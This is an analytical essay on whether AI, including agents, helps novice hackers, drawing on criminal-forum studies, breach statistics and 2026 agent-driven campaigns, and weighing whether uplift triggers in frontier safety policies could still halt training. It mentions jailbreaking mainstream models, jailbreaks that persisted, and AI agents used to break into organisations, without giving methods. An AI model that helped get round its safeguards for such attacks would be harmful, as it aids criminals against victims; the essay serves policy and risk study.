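Criminal forums come closer to showing what share of attackers benefit from AI, because ordinary users post there as well as the people who make the news. In 2023 Sophos studied four of these forums in *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*. On two of them it found fewer than 100 posts about AI, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrency over a similar period. Many users thought ChatGPT was overrated, and some accused the sellers of criminal chatbots of fraud. Unskilled users, or "script kiddies", were keen to make malware with AI, but often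 couldn't get past refusals or understand the errors in the code.

A year later, Sophos found only a slight shift, as it reported in *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*. By 2026 AI had become a prominent topic, although Sophos could not confirm many of the criminals' claims about it.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) reached a similar conclusion about beginners in a much larger study, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*. They used the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, which goes back more than 15 years. They searched it for AI-related words and kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025.

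The researchers used software to sort the threads by topic, then analysed about 3,200 themselves. They chose 300 at random and 300 from across the topics. An open-weight AI model identified the other 2,603 as being about "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. One researcher also read more than 20,000 discussions to get to know the communities.

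The researchers found that the AI model's detailed labels were almost always wrong and did not use them. The model's count of 106 threads in which someone overcame a barrier with AI, about one thread in a thousand, is therefore not a reliable estimate. The researchers based their conclusions on their own reading, so they can describe what was typical but can't give the percentage of novices who benefited.

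The researchers found that low-skilled users got little out of AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts already circulating on the forums. Users said they had to know what to ask for and be able to spot and fix mistakes. When beginners posted malware they had made with AI, more experienced users often mocked it. AI mostly helped people who could already program, who used it instead of searching for an error message or copying code from a website. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new vulnerability.

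This evidence is directly relevant to uplift because the scripts are part of the baseline. But the researchers relied on users' written accounts of their own experience and did not measure how much AI added to the scripts.

They also think people overstate how much criminal chatbots teach beginners to hack. They found many requests for free access and long discussions about the future of AI crime, but no significant evidence that beginners had learned to hack or built working tools with these chatbots. Interest in these services has fallen since early 2024, as users turned to jailbreaking mainstream models. *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, a review by another security firm, ReliaQuest, also found that most criminals prefer to use existing models.

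Jailbreaking became harder too. From late 2024, users complained that jailbreaks usually stopped working within a week. Altered open-weight models avoided that problem, but users found them slower and much less useful. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards do hinder novices, even though people can get around them. Their conclusion is more credible because they are openly critical of the AI industry, and they acknowledge that it may be surprising coming from them.

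The researchers also give a social explanation for the chatbots' limited role. Newcomers to these forums want company and a hacker identity as well as technical knowledge, and many users dislike talking to a machine. This may be true of people who join forums, but someone who only wants to steal data doesn't need company.

AI made more difference to fraud and bots. Users mass-produced web pages for ad revenue, ran social media bots, wrote e-books to sell and cloned voices for romance scams. Such schemes earn very little per page or victim, so they depend on cheap automation, which many already had before AI. One group sold fake nude pictures of real women for $1 each. These schemes can do serious harm, but few involve breaking into a computer, so a trigger based on cyberattacks would probably not cover them.

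### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads. The extra seven months added about 11,000 threads a month, up from about 2,600. Some of that rise may come from changes in which forums the collection covers, but interest in AI had clearly grown.

From January 2026, forum users widely adopted Anthropic's Claude for writing code, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it. Others announced that they had finished a program with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Users discussed AI agents mostly for dull administrative work and running bots. Rapid7 had a similar impression in June, reporting that criminals were not taking up autonomous hacking as expected.

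The study's abstract leaves out this change. It describes "some early adoption" and says that criminals are not widely using AI to overcome a lack of skill. According to the conclusion, part of that description applies to the end of 2025, and criminals have widely adopted vibe coding since then, though only those who were already skilled use it effectively. Quoting the abstract alone therefore understates how much criminals use AI, as does the headline of the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*. But the abstract and the conclusion agree that low-skilled people had gained little, which is the point that matters most to the objector.

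The evidence for 2026 is thinner than for earlier years. The researchers read 575 threads from the extended data, 548 of them selected by the AI model. They had warned that threads chosen this way would by themselves give a "wholly misleading" picture of what forum users do, because the model selects threads where people talk about vibe coding. The new sample may therefore exaggerate how widely criminals have adopted vibe coding. It is less likely to have missed successful beginners, since the model was used to find posts like theirs.

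A bigger gap is that the collection leaves out closed groups and covers only forums anyone can join. People who do well with AI may also keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI worked for beginners, somebody on the forums would be selling tools, guides or services based on it, and they found hardly any. That is a good argument about coding assistants, which take practice to use well, but it is weaker for an agent that costs nothing and follows instructions in ordinary language, because its users have less need of a guide.

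### Breaches, crime figures and exploited flaws

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. Attackers got in with stolen logins in 13% of them and through software flaws in 31%. The 31% includes all such breaches, whether or not the attacker used AI. However, the headline of *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), from Thailand's national computer security team, ThaiCERT, puts AI-assisted attacks at 31% of recent breaches.

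Verizon reports that the median attacker sought AI's help with 15 techniques. Some of these results come from Anthropic's study of banned accounts, so the "median attacker" is probably someone already known to use AI, and the figure can't show what share of all attackers do. Most of the malware that people developed with AI used familiar techniques, which typically had 55 existing examples, and less than 2.5% used rare ones. A novice could in principle have found one of those examples instead of using AI, as the forum users did with their scripts.

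Verizon's damage figures are mixed. Ransomware was involved in 48% of breaches, up from 44% the year before, but 69% of victims refused to pay and the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. Verizon doesn't break these figures down by the attackers' skill or use of AI, so nobody can tell from them how much of the damage novices using AI caused.

The data also end in November 2025, before the latest advances in frontier models, as Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) acknowledges. According to CGTN (2026), Verizon judged that AI mainly automated and scaled up techniques that defenders already knew how to detect, but warned that this assessment might be obsolete.

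The Straits Times' *South Korea, Japan buffeted by hacks as AI lowers bar for cybercriminals* (2026) reports that South Korea's government recorded 1,236 cyber incidents in the first half of 2026, 20% more than a year earlier. Ransomware rose by 76.8% and attacks that overload websites with traffic rose by 56.7%, but cases of server hacking fell. Of these figures, the server hacking count is the one most likely to have risen if AI had been helping many novices break into South Korean servers by June.

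However, such figures probably depend on victims reporting attacks. Only 15 of the more than 90 organisations in the Seoul case had reported a breach, so figures based on reports would have missed about five in six. The group's leader used AI to break into about 41 organisations a month, while South Korea's 1,236 incidents average about 206 a month. If all his victims had reported, he alone would have raised the monthly total by about a fifth. Even if only a very small share of attackers rely on AI, they could therefore account for a large share of attacks.

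Counts of exploited flaws are another indirect measure. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the number of flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

A steady share sounds as if nothing has changed, but it is a share of a much larger total:

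flaws exploited = flaws recorded × share exploited

For 2026 this gives about 100,000 × 0.014 = 1,400. The total for 2025 was less than half as large, so the same share gives fewer than 700. The number of exploited flaws has at least doubled. If AI had found only obscure flaws that no attacker wanted, the share should have fallen by about half. The 2026 number may still rise, since attackers have had little time to exploit the flaws recorded in the autumn.

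This still doesn't mean that attacks have doubled, because attackers may use one flaw once and another thousands of times. It also doesn't show how many of the attackers were novices, although unfixed flaws give them plenty of opportunity. Verizon found that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to completely fix one had risen from 32 days to 43.

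### How far the autumn campaigns overtake the forum study

The forum data stop on 10 July 2026, and Artex appeared the same month. The Seoul group's leader began relying on AI at the end of August, and SOCRadar's evidence on BabidiGhost starts in October. The Hacker News reported two later campaigns. In one, a lone attacker used AI agents to steal emergency dispatch records in Taipei (*Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records*, 2026). In the other, an operation used 44 agents against Japanese targets (*CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets*, 2026).

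These attacks weaken one of the forum study's main explanations for why beginners did badly with coding assistants, which was that they couldn't tell what was wrong with the code or how to fix it. An agent runs its own code, reads the errors and tries again. BabidiGhost's jailbreak also kept working much longer than the week or less that forum users had come to expect. Hughes and colleagues' finding that low-skilled people gain little from AI is therefore good evidence about the tools of 2025 and early 2026, but not about agents such as Artex.

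The study's evidence on how many novices benefit is harder to dispute. The autumn campaigns were few, and some of the attackers were not beginners. The strongest support for the objection is CrowdStrike's judgement that a 26-year-old suspected of hacking South Korean banks would probably have failed without AI. The Straits Times also reports that TrendAI counted 86 security incidents in Japan in September, 37% more than in July. But in October the authorities in both countries were still investigating whether the attackers had used AI in many of the breaches.

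The study's emphasis on money also fits the autumn cases well. Forum users could finish a program with AI and still not earn anything from it, and BabidiGhost and the Seoul group had little confirmed income from their many break-ins. An analyst at the rating agency Fitch found that the South Korean bank breaches had not yet caused material financial losses, though she expected fines and compensation to follow. Agents may have made break-ins much easier without helping criminals as much to earn money from them. If so, novices could become a large share of attackers well before they cause much of the damage.

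There are many reports of AI-assisted attacks but few of novices succeeding with AI. Up to July 2026, novices who depended on AI were probably a small share of attackers. Their share may have grown quickly since then, but nobody has measured it, and no published figure shows that they caused a large part of the damage.

### Data that would settle it

The cheapest step would be to repeat the forum study on threads from after July 2026, with a larger random sample and less reliance on an AI model to choose what to read. Benoît Dupont, a criminologist who has also studied criminals' discussions of AI, suggests tracking how often sellers on underground markets claim that their products use AI. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* presents this as a possible early warning. But tracking these claims would measure advertising, and sellers have falsely described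 many products as AI.

Police could provide a better estimate of the share of attackers who are novices dependent on AI. For each person they arrest for hacking, they could record the person's training, the AI tools on their devices, and whether they had broken into anything before using AI. This wouldn't require many arrests. If 20 of 200 suspects were novices who depended on AI, the estimate would be 10%, give or take about four percentage points. It would probably be too high, because careless people are easier to catch.

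The best starting point for measuring damage may be the almost one hundred organisations that already supply Verizon with data, including police forces, investigators and insurance brokers. Verizon converts their records into a common format. The organisations could add signs of AI use, an estimate of the attacker's skill and the victim's losses to these records. Because AI often leaves no trace, the resulting figure for damage would be a minimum.

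## Whether a threshold already crossed can still halt training

Suppose the objector is right that AI already meets a trigger based on help to novices. The objector's last premise is that such a trigger is useless for halting further training. "Useless" could mean that developers can no longer learn anything about the next model from the trigger, that a halt can't take away help people already have, or that developers have ignored the trigger once and will do so again. Someone could accept one of these arguments and reject the others.

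### A trigger that is always on

A trigger can serve as a warning that the next model may be dangerous. How good a warning it is depends on how much more often it fires before a dangerous model than before a safe one. Suppose developers put the chance that their next model is dangerous at 20%. If the trigger then fires, Bayes' rule gives the new chance:

P(dangerous, given that it fired) = 0.20 × a / (0.20 × a + 0.80 × b)

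where a is how often the trigger fires before dangerous models and b is how often it fires before safe ones.

| Fires before a dangerous model | Fires before a safe model | Chance of danger if it fires | Chance of danger if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 100% | 100% | 20% | It always fires |

A trigger that free tools already meet belongs in the bottom row. The objector is right that the assistance version can't serve as a warning about the next model, because a beginner can get usable help with part of an attack from an uncensored model no matter what the next model is like.

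Losing the trigger as a warning removes one possible reason to halt training, but it doesn't give developers a reason to continue. Suppose a halt would do 10 units of harm, by whatever measure people care about, and would prevent 40 units if the model is dangerous. At a 20% chance of danger, the halt would prevent 8 units of expected harm, so it isn't worthwhile. A trigger informative enough to raise that chance to 69% would make the halt worthwhile, because the expected harm prevented would be about 28 units. An uninformative trigger wouldn't change the decision. But if a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm, the expected harm at 20% is already 20 units, and a halt is worthwhile before anyone runs a test.

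A trigger can also mark a level of harm that people have decided not to accept. If a city has decided to ban cars from its centre when air pollution passes a limit, and pollution has already been above that limit for a year, the limit still applies and the ban is overdue. Likewise, if the harm from AI help to novices is already unacceptable, that is a reason to halt training now.

This reply works well for the harm version of the trigger, which is defined by severe damage. It works poorly for the assistance version, since hardly anyone would call a slightly better phishing email unacceptable. It also shifts the burden of proof to anyone who uses it to defend the trigger, who must then show that novices using AI cause severe damage. No published figure shows that.

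### What a halt could still prevent

Open-weight models and free attack programs would stay in use during a halt. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies' safety policies differ in whether they include deleting a model's weights or only pausing development. Deletion works only while the developer holds every copy of the weights.

So a halt can't undo the help that novices already have. It might still limit the next increase, because open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by about half a year. As an invented example, suppose 60% of novices can complete a certain attack with the best open-weight model and 70% with the best closed one, and both figures normally rise by 10 points every six months. Suppose also that open-weight developers can catch up with closed models but can't overtake them.

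| Novices who succeed with the best open-weight model | No halt | Only closed developers halt | All developers halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After 6 months | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| After 12 months | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| After 18 months | 90% | 70% | 60% |

If only the closed developers stop, novices who use free models notice no difference for six months, but after 18 months the halt has prevented a rise of 20 points. If everyone stops, the halt has prevented a rise of 30 points after the same 18 months.

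The real benefit would probably be smaller. Moonshot and Z.ai might well overtake American companies that had stopped, although more slowly if they depend on copying closed models. People can also get more out of an existing model by giving it a larger computing budget or a better program for running agents. The figures in the last column would therefore rise slowly even if every developer kept to the agreement.

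A halt would do little for people with unpatched servers, since BabidiGhost needed only a cheap existing model to break into those. But one-time codes and lists of approved addresses stopped his agent. If later models could get a beginner past precautions like these, a halt would most help the people who have taken them. Whether later models could do this is unknown, but OpenAI's models have already broken into UK AISI's hardened network, so it would be unwise to assume they couldn't.

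The argument that a halt comes too late is therefore a good objection to the claim that a halt would end AI-assisted crime by novices, but a weak one if the aim is only to stop the problem from getting worse.

### Whether anyone would obey

Some recent evidence supports the argument from past behaviour. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training a model at a threshold unless it could be sure of safety. Semafor reported that one executive saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". In the critical commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz agreed with another observer that Anthropic had stopped pretending it had red lines at which it would pause alone.

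Anthropic explains in the policy that it made the change because, if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment because of what its competitors might do.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes commitments to halt if a dangerous capability emerges before the protections against it are ready. Most companies never promised to halt just because a model reached a threshold, so a company that had the protections ready and went on training kept its promise.

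Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons is a good example because it concerns people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the protections for that threshold while still working out whether the model had reached it (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, 2025). More than a year later, Anthropic's policy still commits it to maintaining or improving those protections, which include filters on the model's answers and a programme for finding jailbreaks. The threshold hasn't halted training, but it has still been useful since Anthropic began to treat it as crossed.

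The evidence that developers ignore halts is therefore weaker than it appears. The closest thing to a test was OpenAI's experience with Astra, when the company paused some training. OpenAI also described a much smaller trigger that stops work by default. If its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

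Discarding a trigger because nobody obeyed it would also let a developer avoid stopping at the next one by ignoring it. The same reasoning would justify discarding the assistance version today, the success version once a trial confirmed what agents do for beginners, and eventually the harm version.

None of this shows that developers would obey a novice trigger, and they may not. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence. He is writing about promises to pause that depend partly on guesses about how competitors will respond, but evidence about novices is also ambiguous because it depends on the choice of baseline. A company that would lose money by stopping will prefer the baseline that lets it continue. A clear measure and an outside judge would help, but a voluntary policy that the company can rewrite provides neither.

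### How a moving baseline hides the increase

Suppose 10% of novices could complete a certain attack before AI, 60% can with today's free models, and 65% can with a new model. The new model's uplift is 5 percentage points over the rate with free models and 55 points over the rate before AI.

Suppose the trigger requires an uplift of 10 points over the best free alternative, and each new model soon has a free equivalent.

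| Model | Novices who succeed | Uplift over the best free model | Uplift over the world before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 65% | 5 points | 55 points |
| Its successor | 70% | 5 points | 60 points |
| The one after that | 75% | 5 points | 65 points |

This trigger never fires, even if the success rate keeps rising until nearly every novice succeeds. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model can look safe compared with what is already available, while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this to the frog that fails to notice the water getting hotter.

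*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects most strongly to moving baselines for open-weight models. It accepts that comparing a release with other available models can help judge what it adds, but calls it "a slippery slope" to let each open-weight release depend on a comparison with the previous one.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that a threshold for cyberattacks usually measure the risk that AI adds, because cyberattacks would happen without AI. It also recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If AI raises novices' success rate from 60% to 65%, or from 1% to 6%, the same number of attempts produces the same number of extra successful attacks. But the relative increases are 8% and 500%, so a company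 could make a model look more or less alarming by choosing which kind of figure to publish.

In this example, a halt that every developer joined would prevent 15 points of uplift over three models, the next one and its successors. The 55-point figure overstates that effect because 50 of those points come from models people already have, and the 5-point figure understates it because it covers only the next model. Deciding whether to halt therefore requires a forecast of how much uplift the industry as a whole will add, which can't be obtained by comparing one new model with an older one.

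### Policies that depend on what competitors do

Several companies' safety policies already allow for a moving baseline. Thirteen organisations had published safety policies by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them considered competitors' models when assessing the risk from their own.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the most detailed clause on other developers' releases. It lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

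Google's September 2025 policy allowed weaker security for a model that was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Meta's policy had a stricter test of responsibility, under which a model reached the critical threshold only if the harmful scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this means if two equally capable models are available, neither reaches the threshold, because attackers could use the other one.

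Anthropic's policy had a similar clause until the 2026 rewrite. The current version commits the company to following its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

The reasoning behind these clauses has some merit. If criminals can get an equally capable model without safeguards, one company's safeguards may not make the world much safer, and they cost money. Williams and colleagues reply that the risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both models together.

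Novices seem less likely than skilled hackers to meet the conditions about knowledge and switching. A beginner may use ChatGPT every day without having heard of GLM-5.3 or knowing how to run an altered copy of it. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards because such a copy existed, that beginner would get help without looking for it. This is a problem for the objector, who also assumes that novices can use tools that are available to anyone. But hosted services such as Abliteration.ai make switching much easier than it was in 2025, so this reply to the objector may become weaker.

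These clauses only relax safeguards, but a trigger for halting training would have the same weakness if it included a similar clause. One open-weight developer that ignored the agreement could release everyone else from it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the related worry that if companies count the risky models they *expect* from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

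Williams and colleagues illustrate the underlying mistake with the example of a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines and died of the resulting disease. Exposure at any two of the mines would have been enough to cause it, so each mine could argue that its own asbestos made no difference. Some courts would hold every mine liable. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

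### Repairing the trigger

A drafter could respond to the objection by rewriting the trigger instead of abandoning it. There are at least five ways to do so.

| Repair | Does AI already meet it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed historical baseline | Very probably, on undefended practice targets | Once met, it stays met |
| Condition based on harm | No published figure shows that it does | Comes after the damage, or relies on a disputed forecast |
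| Graded steps | Probably the lower steps | Needs repeated trials |
| Use for release rules only | Very probably, if it measures success on practice targets | Doesn't halt training |
| Higher skill level | It depends on the wording, but Astra has reached OpenAI's top cyber threshold | No longer concerns novices |

A fixed baseline stays the same as new tools appear. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 for its biological threshold, and Anthropic gives "the best AI models as of 2023" as an example of a baseline for its threshold on new kinds of biological weapon. But the success rate of people using the baseline tools can still change. If software owners use AI to fix their software faster, fewer novices would succeed with the tools of 2021 today than in 2021. Researchers would therefore need to keep testing people who have only the old tools instead of relying on the old success rate.

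*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) shows how a drafter might combine a fixed baseline with a condition based on harm. It estimates risk twice, first assuming that attackers make no significant use of AI, then assuming that every attacker in the scenario makes full use of it. The difference is the risk that AI adds. The scenarios range from phishing by the least capable attackers to a ransomware attack on a small business by a more capable group, so a drafter could see whether novices account for much of the added harm. The method makes the assumptions explicit, but it can't make up for the lack of good figures on how many novices attack.

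Graded steps best answer the objection that a threshold AI has already crossed is always triggered. Suppose an agreement sets steps at 25%, 50% and 75% of novices completing an attack on a defended network. At 25%, developers must check the identity of anyone who wants help with hacking. At 50%, they may no longer release the weights of new models, and at 75% they stop training. If AI has already passed the 25% step, that step can't provide a warning about the next model, but the other two still can. Anthropic suggests something similar for AI that automates AI research, where it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding protections. The drawback is that every step needs a new trial, which gives companies another chance to dispute the result.

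Using a novice trigger only to decide what developers may release avoids the hardest question, whether help to novices justifies a halt at all. Just before release is a natural time to act, and for open-weight models it is the last chance. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reserves the most intensive testing, outside audits and monitoring for open-weight releases that are more capable than the best closed models. Under the framework, the added risk counts as minimal if a model offers only what people can already get cheaply elsewhere.

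That last point brings back the moving baseline, which *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* rejects for open-weight models. The more recent document partly anticipates the problem, noting that most evaluations don't compare models systematically with existing tools and that further training after release can weaken a model's safety protections. A comparison at the time of release therefore can't show how much harm the model will eventually do. A release rule with a fixed baseline would be safer, but it would probably prohibit many open-weight models that defenders find useful.

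The remaining way to fix the trigger is to raise the level of skill or ability it describes. Karnofsky's tripwire for state hacking programmes does this, and criminal chatbots fall far short of it. However, OpenAI's Critical threshold is also very demanding, and Astra has already reached it. If a trigger is useless once crossed, raising the level only postpones the objection. A higher trigger would also fail to cover the damage that thousands of beginners could do to small, poorly defended organisations without any state's help.

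A fixed baseline with graded steps looks like the best of these options for a halt. It measures how much AI has already helped novices, and it can trigger again when a model reaches the next step. The drafter would have to choose the steps before anyone knew which models would reach them, because otherwise companies could set each step just beyond what their next model could do.

### Who wants to halt or slow training, and on what condition

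The main proposals of autumn 2026 don't depend on whether AI helps novice hackers. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by the head of Anthropic (Amodei, 2026), called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. It mentions cyberattacks among the risks but doesn't make training conditional on what beginners can do.

Amodei (2026) was more specific in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. The legislation would also slow frontier development and limit how quickly AI could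 help build its successors.

Two of Amodei's proposals could stop or delay some work. The government could block a release, an internal use or a training run that presented an unacceptable risk to the public. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Help to novices could in principle count as an unacceptable risk. But Amodei writes that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on the developer's safeguards and testing, which suggests that he would usually address help to novices by improving the safeguards and testing.

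Acting on its own, Anthropic has also delayed a training run by six weeks and tried a 14-day wait. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much difference these measures would make. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which models how AI may develop.

| Measure | Estimated delay to full automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait, required by law | About 2 months |
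| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up | About 2 weeks |

The six-week delay is estimated to postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, partly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. All these figures are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs, but they illustrate that stopping one run falls far short of stopping progress. The same applies to any halt that a novice trigger might set off.

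Lifland wants to go much further than Amodei. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, but expects disputes over its judgements because the science of assessing risk is immature. He prefers limiting computing power to blocking models that reach certain levels of ability.

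*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) explains how such a limit could work. AI companies would disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check. The companies would then have to move most of the computing power they use to improve AI to other purposes, such as serving customers and safety research. In one illustration, the share used to improve AI falls from 64% to 19%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think the cap would probably not be enough by itself, and would use the year to set up something more durable.

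The main advantage of a limit on computing power over a capability trigger is that it doesn't depend on evidence about novices, so criminal chatbots and uncensored models can't make it out of date. Its main disadvantage is that it applies equally to safe and dangerous work. AI Futures Project accepted in August that a well-run system based on risk would be ideal, because it would reward companies for choosing safer methods. But it worried that a hostile or incompetent government could misuse risk assessments, because they are subjective.

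Irving defends a pause by a single company. The company would announce that it had stopped frontier training, define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, and move staff to safety work and products. It would resume training if no other company followed, which partly addresses Anthropic's worry about falling behind, since the company wouldn't have to wait indefinitely while its competitors went ahead. The pause also doesn't depend on a trigger, so the company could begin it without settling whether AI has already met one.

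Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that US Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The blocking power could apply to models that help novice hackers if the law defined such models as unsafe. The draft would also override state AI laws. Amodei opposes broad federal pre-emption and wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

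Support for a novice trigger is therefore mostly indirect. Companies do worry about AI helping people with limited expertise, but Anthropic's threshold for such help, which covers chemical and biological weapons, calls for safeguards and not a halt. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* supports trials that compare people with and without AI, and mentions cyber risk as a subject for them. Opponents of capability triggers, such as Lifland, mostly object that governments and companies can't judge the triggers reliably. Uren argues from the spread of free models, but not against a halt. If the objector's last premise is right, it rules out a novice trigger, but none of these proposals for slowing AI relies on one.
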